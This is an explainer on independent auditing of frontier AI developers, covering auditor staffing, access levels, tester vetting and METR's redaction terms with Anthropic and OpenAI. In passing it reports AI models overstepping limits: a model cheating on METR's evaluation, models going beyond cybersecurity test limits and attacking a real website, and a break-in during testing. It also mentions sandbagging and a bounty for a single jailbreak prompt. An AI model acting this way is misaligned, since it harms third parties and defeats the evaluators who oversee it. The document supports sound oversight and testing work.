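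The largest developers would also need an assessment from an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. An applicant for a licence would have to show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, report its sources of funding, and list the technical qualifications of its assessors and subcontractors. This is much harder than showing independence from one developer. Keller's grading work could count against her whoever her unnamed client was, whereas under a narrower rule it might not matter in an audit of Google if she could prove that the client was OpenAI. The bill also provides for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences, and these would need some of the same people.

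LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Irwin thinks it is unlikely to pass in this Congress. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are preparing another bill for the next Congress. Jacobs told Irwin that it would include a transition period in which the government would do some of the verifying while outside organisations built capacity. This would give those organisations more time, but the government would need many of the same experts.

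### Keeping a promise and promising enough

Suppose a developer's framework requires it to run a virology test before every release and to add stronger safeguards if a model scores above 40%. The latest model scores 43%. A compliance auditor would check whether the developer ran the test on the model it released and then added the safeguards. Most of the evidence is in logs, emails and records of decisions, so an experienced auditor with no background in biology could do much of this work, with an evaluation scientist to confirm that the test ran as described.

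Judging whether the developer's practices are good enough is a different job. The assessors would have to ask why the threshold is 40%, whether the test measures skills that would help someone make a weapon, whether better prompting would have raised the score to 60%, and whether the safeguards would stop a determined person. That takes someone like Keller, an evaluation scientist and a skilled red-teamer. The assessors might find that the developer had kept all its promises but that the promises were too weak.

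Compliance audits also give developers a reason to promise little. The FRONTIER Act would limit this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. If a developer makes a vague promise, such as "robust" safeguards, its auditor must either decide what counts as robust, which requires the scarcer experts, or accept the developer's own definition.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Keller could estimate how much a model helps with one step of growing a virus, but like most evaluation scientists, she has no training in weighing that against the value of faster drug research.

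Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because it doesn't put detailed technical standards into law. Verifiers could change their methods as the models change, but they would also have to make the hard judgments themselves. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warns that reliable evaluations are still "notoriously difficult" to build. Until methods settle, verifiers can't give much of this work to junior staff with a manual.

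A verifier would also have a strong reason to hire good people. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. At higher levels, auditors rely less on unverified claims from the developer.

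| Level | Duration | What auditors do | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Test several versions of one system with its safeguards on and off, and interview key staff | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Also inspect logs and past decisions, repeat some of the developer's own tests, and interview staff across the company | By mid-2026, according to the paper's January forecast |
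| 3, high | Several years | Get full access to every model and examine any area of concern | Not yet |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Look for active deception, with a full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and management | Not yet |

The paper recommends level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Audits at these levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch a developer that is lying.

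A compliance audit could in principle run at any of these levels, but an auditor needs at least level 2 to conclude that a company's practices are good enough, because a level 1 audit mostly covers one system. Brundage and colleagues describe how an auditor might correctly find that a company's flagship product is well controlled, yet miss a riskier internal model that has more permissions and that customers never see.

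Level 2 also needs rarer skills. Auditors have to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and this can involve studying the model's internal workings. They also have to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public uses. Few people can do either well, and those who can are often not the right people to interview a manager about how a release decision was really made. Level 3 would need a lead auditor for several years and many subcontractors. A specialist who spent years inside one developer would have little time to check its rivals.

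### An illustrative staffing estimate

The team sizes below are assumptions, chosen to show how many people different rules might require. Suppose one assessment takes six people three months, and six developers each need three assessments a year, which is about the pace of the risk evaluations in the Massachusetts bill. Each assessment takes 18 person-months, so the 18 assessments take 324 person-months a year, or 27 people working full time. METR's 25 technical staff would fall just short of that even if they did no other work.

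| Assumptions | Full-time people |
|---|---|
| Six people for three months, three times a year, at six developers | 27 |
| The same, but once a year | 9 |
| The same as the first row, but at ten developers | 45 |
| The same as the first row, but staff spend only half their time on assessments | 54 |
| Compliance audit only, with four people for two months, once a year, at six developers | 4 |
| Twelve people for four months, three times a year, at six developers | 72 |

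On these assumptions, compliance audits like those in Illinois would be fairly easy to staff. Frequent assessments of whether practices are good enough would be harder to staff, especially if they run continuously. The last row amounts to a permanent team of 12 at each developer. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors may want something closer to that, since *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) refers to "ongoing assessment".

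The annual average also understates demand in busy periods. If each of the accord's six signatories began a six-person assessment in January 2027, they would need 36 people at once. Spreading the assessments over the year would still require 36 people if no developer accepted an assessor who had just seen a rival's unreleased model.

Money is a smaller obstacle. Employing 27 people at the salaries METR advertised in March would cost between $7.7 million and $13.6 million a year, before computing and other expenses. Six of the world's richest technology companies could easily pay that between them.

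The total is also a poor guide to the demand for the rarest skills. If one member of each six-person team is a biologist, the 18 assessments need 54 person-months of biologists' time a year, or four and a half full-time biologists. But biologists like Keller might have only one month a year to spare, in which case the auditors would need 54 of them, all with the right expertise and no disqualifying ties.

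Besides METR, other nonprofits and government institutes have people who could do some of this work, though they have their own work to do. Automated monitoring could also reduce the hours needed. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, told Irwin that ongoing auditing is "a really intensive ask" but probably not an insurmountable one.

### What audit and security firms can supply

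Commercial firms are the obvious source of additional auditors, and some developers may have to use them. METR takes no money from AI companies, so a developer that wants to pay its auditor can't hire METR on ordinary terms.

Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people might attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's management, controls and evidence. She thinks an assessment needs both and that neither background qualifies someone to judge every part of an AI system. Her firm offers assurance expertise, but she does not estimate how many people it could supply for audits of frontier developers.

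She also points to a new joint service from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service combines SOC 2, a common examination of how companies protect data, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. It could bring many accountants into AI work, but testing a business's customer-service agent is very different from judging whether an unreleased model could help start an epidemic.

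Even so, accountants and security assessors could take over work that doesn't require scarcer experts. If they filled three of the six places on each team in the first estimate, the need for evaluation scientists and subject specialists would fall from 27 full-time people to between 13 and 14. They might fill nearly every place in a compliance audit, but the firms would still have to compete for scientists and specialists to do the harder assessments.

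New rules could also limit who can sell this work. California has created a registry of AI auditors and barred anyone not on it from offering an AI audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. An established firm can probably handle the paperwork more easily than a virologist who wants to do one audit a year, so Keller might have to work through a firm.

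A firm that can't find enough specialists may narrow the audit to what its own staff can check. Desai warns that customers might then mistake a favourable report on a few controls for an endorsement of the whole system.

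## How developers choose who may test their models

An evaluator that has found the right people still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The developer also decides who does the testing, what they can see and when they have to finish.

### From invitation to report

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in six weeks and wants an outside opinion on the model's skill in virology. It first has to decide which kind of opinion it wants. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes several. Outside organisations can run their own tests on an early version of a model or review OpenAI's methods and evidence. Subject specialists like Keller can also try tasks from their field and fill in a survey about how much the model helped.

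This choice limits what outsiders can discover. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible and asked outsiders to review the work. OpenAI argued that few organisations other than the big AI developers had the equipment and skill to run such experiments. The reviewers' comments led OpenAI to change the experiments, but people who review a developer's evidence may never learn what a different test would have found.

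The developer then picks an organisation, and sometimes the individuals too. OpenAI said it would choose members of its Red Teaming Network for each project according to "the right fit". Keller could have joined the network and never been asked to work on a project, without knowing whether OpenAI had no virology to test or did not want her.

OpenAI also decides which version of the model testers can use. By default, it gives them the version it plans to release. If it agrees that a test needs a less restricted version, it may provide a "helpful-only" model, which answers every request, even harmful ones. Keller would want that model, because when a model refuses a question, she learns that the safeguards worked on that question but not what information the model could provide without them.

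Developers often give testers little time. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said its longest continuous pre-release test lasted more than three weeks, and another said more than two. Some of the testers Axios spoke to in July 2026 had only days, and shared connections with usage caps were common.

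A cap on daily attempts makes a short test much more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Suppose an evaluator wants to try each of 200 tasks ten times, and its share of the connection allows 100 attempts a day. The full test would take 20 days. In five days, the evaluator could try each task only two or three times. If the model succeeds at a dangerous task one time in ten, ten attempts have a 65% chance of revealing this and two have a 19% chance.

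After the tests, the evaluator writes a report, which OpenAI reviews and approves before publication. The developer then decides whether to invite the evaluator back. Evaluators who want another invitation have one reason to stay on a developer's "good side", in Lawrence Chan's words. Even METR could not count on repeat invitations at first. It tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, but then seemed to have no special access for some time, according to AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracked developers' safety practices.

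An evaluator that depends on developers to invite it back might soften its findings without being asked. The month after METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, OpenAI said it would ask for METR's help with the Hugging Face break-in, which is some evidence against this worry. But METR is well known enough that people would notice if OpenAI dropped it, and a small evaluator has less of that protection.

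Refusals are hard to count because an organisation that never hears from a developer has little to publish, and one that gets a contract may have to keep its terms secret, as OpenAI's sample agreement requires. Developers may therefore often turn away their critics even if few evaluators complain in public. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites research showing that developers' policies vary widely and that some give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

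### Rules for vetting individuals

Some programmes rely more on rules than on personal invitations. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber uses identity checks and tiers of permission to control access to a model's most sensitive security abilities, according to The Machine Herald (2026). Its main purpose is to help people defend computer systems. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the break-in.

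An identity check can't establish that someone is honest, and The Machine Herald questions whether the system would stop determined attackers. The advantage of an identity check over an invitation is that the developer's critics and admirers can both pass, provided the developer doesn't add another test.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) invited a "vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and let newcomers apply. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer five restricted biology questions. Keller could apply without knowing anyone at OpenAI, and the prize would reward her for finding a fault. But OpenAI would still decide whether to admit her, and a nondisclosure agreement would cover everything she found.

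The European Union has published qualifications for testers in its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which shows developers of general-purpose AI how to comply with the AI Act. It lists examples of suitable expertise, such as a relevant doctorate, three years' work in the field, or having designed a widely used test. Keller's doctorate and eight years in the laboratory would easily qualify her for an evaluation team. But an independent evaluator also needs its own security procedures and experience of testing models, so she would probably have to join an organisation that has both.

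### What deeper access adds

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. The term "system prompt" in the table means the standing instructions a developer gives its model.

| Level | What testers can do | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black-box | Question the model, read its reasoning, and switch off its safeguards | The system prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, and how well the safeguards work | At least 20 business days |
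| 2, grey-box | Also train the model on their own data and see the probabilities behind its choice of words | Also its testing methods and the model's settings | At least 20 business days |
| 3, white-box | Also examine and change the model's internal workings | Also its full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest level 1 for minor updates and low-risk models, level 2 for large jumps in ability, and level 3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the outside test. A test that lasts less than a week falls far short of even level 1, whatever the testers can see. Companies have provided many of the level 2 tools at some point, and the researchers think the whole level is "clearly within reach". As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed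 model, one whose developer keeps its inner workings private.

Deeper access can reveal abilities that a tester would miss by only asking questions. Suppose a model keeps failing Keller's virology problems. At level 1 she might conclude that it knows little virology. At level 2 an evaluation scientist could train it on a few hundred worked answers, and if its score jumped, that would suggest it already had much of the knowledge. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can also sometimes read off how likely it is to give a particular answer, instead of asking hundreds of times. But a tester with five days will get little use from a thousand pages of internal reports.

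Deeper access also increases the risk of theft. A skilled tester can use a model's output probabilities to work out its size and design. White-box access might let a tester reconstruct some of its parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Under the EU code, developers should run background checks on contractors who might gain access to unreleased parameters, and limit how many people have the least protected kinds of access. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, recommend giving testers only the access they need and only for a fixed period.

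These precautions rule out some testers to whom the developer has no other objection. A developer might let Keller use a level 1 connection from home with a password. For level 3, it might want a background check and several weeks in a guarded room at its offices, which would be hard to combine with her university job. A small nonprofit might not have the security staff to qualify. Experience can also count against an evaluator. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who tests several developers' models could accidentally carry knowledge from one developer to another.

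Developers can avoid some of this narrowing by offering many of the deeper tools through a connection that keeps the parameters on their own servers. They could then accept more testers who work remotely, though building the connection would take engineers' time.

### Security reasons and excuses

The risk of theft justifies checking a tester's identity, background and computer security. It doesn't justify checking what she has written about the company.

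Dangerous information calls for similar checks. If Keller will get detailed answers about growing viruses, the developer should know how she will store those answers. It should also check that the test itself can't do harm. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two outside organisations. Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, identifies the organisations as the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, a security testing company. Irregular had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. The made-up target happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real site.

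A developer therefore has good reason to inspect an outsider's set-up before lending it a model with weakened safeguards. Its own staff's set-ups need the same inspection, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing. Anthropic also had incidents in outside test environments and concluded that it had relied too heavily on the environment as the only barrier, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. A second barrier makes testing safer without excluding any testers.

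Fear of leaks is a less clear-cut reason to reject a tester. A developer can fairly keep a release date or a new feature from its rivals, and a nondisclosure agreement that expires at launch would usually be enough. But AI Lab Watch also counts demonstrations of models misbehaving as possible leaks, and Charnock and colleagues include reputational damage from "concerning model behaviours" in their discussion of security risks. A developer that rejects a tester to prevent that kind of leak is rejecting her because she might find problems with the model.

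Lack of staff time could also hide a preference for friendly testers. Anthropic said it had to provide "significant science and engineering support" in its early work with METR. If a developer has time for only two evaluators, outsiders can't easily tell whether it chose them for their skill or their friendliness. Standard terms and a single staff member to handle requests would let it work with more evaluators.

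Developers would find it harder to exclude critics if they published their criteria, gave rejected applicants a reason, and had someone outside management hear complaints. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewer, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). This gives managers less control over who reviews the reports, but the trust is still part of Anthropic's governance.

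### Tests that the developer does not control

European rules put more limits on the developer's choice, and the European Commission can bypass it. Researchers can also test public models without an invitation.

| Route | Who picks the testers | What they can use |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, before release | The developer, from qualified evaluators | Whatever access the test needs, for 20 business days in most cases |
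| EU code, after release | The developer, using criteria it has published | The public model and the version with the fewest safeguards, free of charge |
| Commission evaluation | The Commission | Up to everything the developer's employees can use |
| Uninvited research | The researchers themselves | The public model |

Signing the EU Code of Practice is voluntary. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI announced that it intended to sign. Developers that sign must have independent evaluators test a model for serious risks, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one with acceptable risks. They can also skip the outside test if they searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. Developers that skip the test for lack of evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding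 whether the model is safe enough to release.

Under the second exception, a shortage of experts can excuse a developer from outside testing, and the developer makes the initial judgment about who is qualified. Suppose the only applicant is a group of three good virologists with no security team. The developer could reject them, perhaps rightly, and report that it had found nobody qualified. The think tank interface had proposed a similar exception that would apply after a four-week search, but it also wanted the EU's AI Office to run an accreditation scheme for evaluators. Developers would then find it harder to reject an accredited applicant as unqualified. In June 2026 the AI Office was still asking experts how qualified and independent evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

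The code's terms for testing after release are more generous. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, developers must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access and publish the criteria for choosing them. Developers may not train models on the tests without permission. They may not sue evaluators or cut off their access for publishing criticism, as long as the evaluators follow safety and disclosure rules. A developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. These terms would protect Keller once she had access, but the developer could still reject her application.

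Only the European Commission can choose testers over a developer's objection. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check the developer's compliance when documents have not settled the matter, or to investigate serious risks across the EU, especially after an alert from its scientific panel. The office must first consult a board of member states, so this power is a tool for investigations and is unlikely to replace routine pre-release testing.

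Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can get much better access than most invited testers do. It can demand the model's parameters and source code, and it can set a minimum speed and capacity for its experts' connection. It can also make the developer switch off any logging it could use to watch the test.

The Commission can recruit experts through an open call, keep a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire through public procurement. A developer may object to an expert and give reasons, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission can dismiss the expert if the objection clearly proves that they don't meet the legal criteria.

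Developers' earlier choices of testers affect whom the Commission can use. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but people who have tested unreleased models have usually signed one. Experts whom developers have never invited have fewer such ties but also less testing experience.

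Researchers who test models uninvited have the most freedom but the least protection. Suppose Keller, working at home, tries to get dangerous virology information from a public chatbot, and the developer suspends her account. She may not know whether an automated system flagged her as a possible terrorist or an employee suspended her because they disliked her last article. Either way, she can't finish the test, and if she broke the terms of service, she may worry about a lawsuit.

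In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for AI evaluation and red-teaming, in a paper that Hurel and colleagues cite. In general, a safe harbor protects people from penalties if they follow set rules. For Keller, it could mean that the developer would not sue her or close her account if she tested in good faith, stored dangerous answers securely and reported them privately first.

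A terrorist could claim to be a researcher. To guard against this, a university or government institute could vouch for people before they begin, though this would bring back some vetting and might exclude amateurs who find real flaws. Keller would still be better off, because the developer would not decide whether she was respectable enough to test its model, but she would have to wait for the model's release.

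## What outside evaluators may publish

A developer that gives an evaluator access may still control what the evaluator can make public. METR's reports are a good record of these terms because METR often states at the top what the developer could change.

### From secret tests to disclosed redactions

METR tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 under nondisclosure agreements, so it could not freely publish its findings. It later said it had also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation and had never meant to claim that it had audited anyone.

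By October 2025, METR could read passages that Anthropic had redacted, or removed before publication. METR (2025) received drafts both with and without these redactions for its review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage. It had similar access when it reviewed a later Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions five passages that METR could read and the public could not. METR (2026) still criticized Anthropic's report, writing in May 2026 that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on an internal survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

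METR negotiated different terms for a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. None of the four had the right to approve the public report. But according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each could remove or anonymise private information about itself, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also wanted to stay on good terms with the companies, so it challenged few redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the assessment.

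The companies could also quit without METR telling anyone, as long as they had not yet approved the release of any private information. There is no evidence that a fifth company joined, did badly and left, but the published report would look exactly the same if one had.

For METR's work in 2026, the terms varied a lot:

| METR's work | What the developer could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
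| Pilot with four developers, published in May | Remove private information about itself, or quit silently | Which removals it judged highly relevant |
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Review and edit METR's summary | That METR had signed off on the edited text |
| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment, October 20 | Veto the review or remove any part of it | That Anthropic had removed nothing |
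| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 5 | Remove any non-public information | That Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence |

The terms did not improve steadily. Anthropic had no right to approve the pilot report in May but could have vetoed the review that METR published in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had agreed to that review before Anthropic announced a new arrangement, and that they expected different terms in future.

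### Anthropic's terms in autumn 2026

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. It also gave them company computers and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). But it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

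Giving up the veto matters because a developer that can only redact has to allow a bad verdict to be published, though it may be able to remove most of the support for it. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public.

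Three weeks later, on November 5, METR showed the public how this could work by publishing an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The work had started on August 12, so most of it came before the October announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Its staff saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received the chance to try them.

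METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. These two rights follow the approach to transparency that METR published on October 14, the day before Anthropic's announcement. METR used both in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A notice before the main text discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and a table lists what METR saw but could not describe, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic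 progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential details that might help rival developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify. According to an Associated Press report cited in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), he defended the redactions by arguing that the material had commercial value and could show rivals how to speed up their own research. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal."

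Readers can check part of the argument. METR's main public estimate, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, is that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgment also draws on the redacted evidence, and METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. The redacted evidence therefore seems to have made METR more confident that the acceleration was real, but not much more certain of its size.

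METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it too. The METR team itself was not unanimous. This ambiguity makes the redactions matter more. A competent evaluator could have reliably reported a single clear measurement on everyone's behalf, but other readers might well reach different conclusions from ambiguous evidence.

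Even so, METR's access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic's public report described a significant speed-up from AI that had not reached a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

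Anthropic could also limit the assessment before there was anything to redact. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. METR disclosed this too, but an evaluator whose only right is to report redactions might have had to keep quiet, because no finding had been redacted. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

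### Reading a redaction notice

Suppose an evaluator hires Keller to help judge whether a developer's safeguards stop people from getting dangerous help with virology. Her team reports three findings to the developer:

1. With its safeguards off, the model beats most virologists on a private test.
2. With its safeguards on, testers still got dangerous answers in 12 of 200 attempts.
3. A separate monitoring system spotted 11 of those 12 attempts within a minute and suspended the accounts.

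The team concludes that the risk of misuse is low. The developer removes the third finding because describing the monitoring system would help people evade it. The published report contains the other two findings, the conclusion, and a notice that the developer removed a finding on which the conclusion significantly depends.

A careful reader can infer that the missing finding was probably reassuring, because the two remaining findings look worrying but the conclusion is reassuring. The reader can't tell whether it concerned a monitoring system, a delay to the release or a promise to hire more staff. A minute might be enough time to copy the answer, and the reader can't decide whether catching 11 of 12 attempts is good enough, which is the most important question in the report.

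If the notice had said that the conclusion did not depend on the missing finding, the reader would know only that Keller's team thought so. For example, the developer might have removed a finding that staff once switched the monitoring off for a weekend. Keller might consider this irrelevant to how well the safeguards work, but a regulator would want to know about it.

Readers can interpret the lack of a notice only if they know the terms. If the evaluator must report every removal, no notice means that the developer removed nothing. In METR's pilot, it meant that METR did not consider any removal highly relevant. If the evaluator is under a strict nondisclosure agreement, readers can't infer anything from the lack of a notice.

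A bare notice also doesn't show whether the developer removed instructions for evading a monitor or an embarrassing number. METR's table of hidden evidence helps because readers can compare each kind of evidence with Anthropic's stated reason for hiding it. Estimates of algorithmic progress fit that reason well, since a rival could learn from them which kinds of research are most productive. Details of bottlenecks fit it too. But according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also reported no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Readers can't see the details behind this claim, which may be the most alarming in the assessment.

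### Secrets on both sides

Evaluators also have secrets. If Keller's team sends its private questions to a model through a connection the developer runs, the developer can record them and later train on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that most work on outside testing has considered the developer's secrets and neglected the evaluator's.

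They define the problem with sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_M is what the owner needs to know from the evaluator. P_E is what the evaluator wants to hide from the owner, and R_E is what the evaluator needs to know from the owner. There is a privacy problem if P_M and R_E overlap, because the evaluator then needs something the owner wants to hide. It is a mutual privacy problem if P_E and R_M also overlap.

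Both overlaps occur in Keller's case. Her team needs a version of the model without safeguards and some proof that the model it tests is the one customers will get, but the developer may want to withhold both. The developer has good reason to inspect the test to make sure the questions are fair and the set-up is safe, though Keller's team wants to keep the questions private.

An evaluator that can't protect its questions may have to use worse ones. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" set, because using the fully private set would have meant sending those puzzles through OpenAI's systems.

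The technical remedies they discuss use special hardware or cryptography. In the hardware approach, the model answers the questions inside a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read, and only an agreed result, such as the score, comes out. Cryptographic methods can in principle compute the same score on encrypted data, so that neither side sees the other's input, but they still take a great deal of computation for large models. Proving which model the evaluator tested is easier. The developer can commit in advance to a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters, which reveals nothing about them but changes if anyone alters them. Someone with access to the released model can then check that the fingerprint matches.

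These tools suit tests with fixed questions and automatic grading. They would be less useful to Keller, who reads the answers and decides what to ask next, and no use for METR's November assessment, which relied on interviews and company records. They also don't resolve how much evaluators should publish. A score from a sealed processor is hard to interpret without the questions, but publishing the questions would spoil the test, so evaluators would have to keep some of their own evidence private even if developers gave up all their redaction rights.

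### Who can check the work inside METR

METR also keeps some information from its own staff. In February 2026 it described rules that sort information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR assigns the model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and staff refer to the developer as the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating a model can generate or read its answers. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews.

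Developers are more likely to share unreleased models with an evaluator that does this, especially one that also works for their rivals. But this practice makes it harder for colleagues to catch each other's mistakes. Suppose a researcher sees playful-panda's score jump on one kind of task and suspects a grading error. She can discuss the task and METR's methods with colleagues, since METR shares these more widely, but most of them can't read the model's answers, where the error would show. Someone who saw the same error in another developer's model might not be free to mention it. METR can add a reviewer to the project, but it has few people to spare, and each added person makes a leak a little more likely.

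The rules also restrict what METR's staff can say in public. Staff are not supposed to use private information to comment on developers, and outside official communications they should avoid sweeping statements, such as saying that no lab has a model close to doing some task. This is sensible, because even a denial can reveal what METR has seen. But it leaves some of the best-informed people outside the developers able to share what they know only in official reports, which developers may have redacted.

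### Whether readers should have to trust the judge

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued in September 2026 that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). She says that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that developers' claims about this are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. She therefore thinks outsiders should spend less effort on verifying claims and more on producing evidence. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would not have to rely on evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions.

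Cotra expects this to help developers learn how their rivals handle safety problems, which they can't easily discuss in private for legal and social reasons. It would also let scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from faster progress, take part in setting standards. Cotra also expects that readers could tell which evaluators were competent, which would make it harder for developers to get away with hiring friendly ones.

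She accepts that redactions and limited staff time make complete openness impossible. When METR investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could, which few people could say of the November assessment.

The best reply to Cotra is McCandlish's point that some evidence would help other labs go faster. Rivals can copy what a developer publishes about monitoring its AI agents, which makes everyone safer, but they can also copy what it publishes about how it made its research twice as fast. People who think AI is advancing too quickly, as many who call for outside evaluators do, should count this as a real drawback.

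The reply applies to some of the most important evidence. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was far more capable than earlier models, the company attributed the gains to human research and not to help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's admission that the most direct evidence for this claim was also what it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Both competitors and people worried about AI improving itself would want to see that evidence.

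Anthropic's stated concern about the pace of AI doesn't justify much secrecy about safety failures, because a rival can't train a better model by learning that a monitor missed a fifth of the bad behaviour it was supposed to catch. The concern is also hard to assess, because redacting training details serves Anthropic's commercial interest too. A company that didn't care about the pace of AI would redact the same details and give the same reason.

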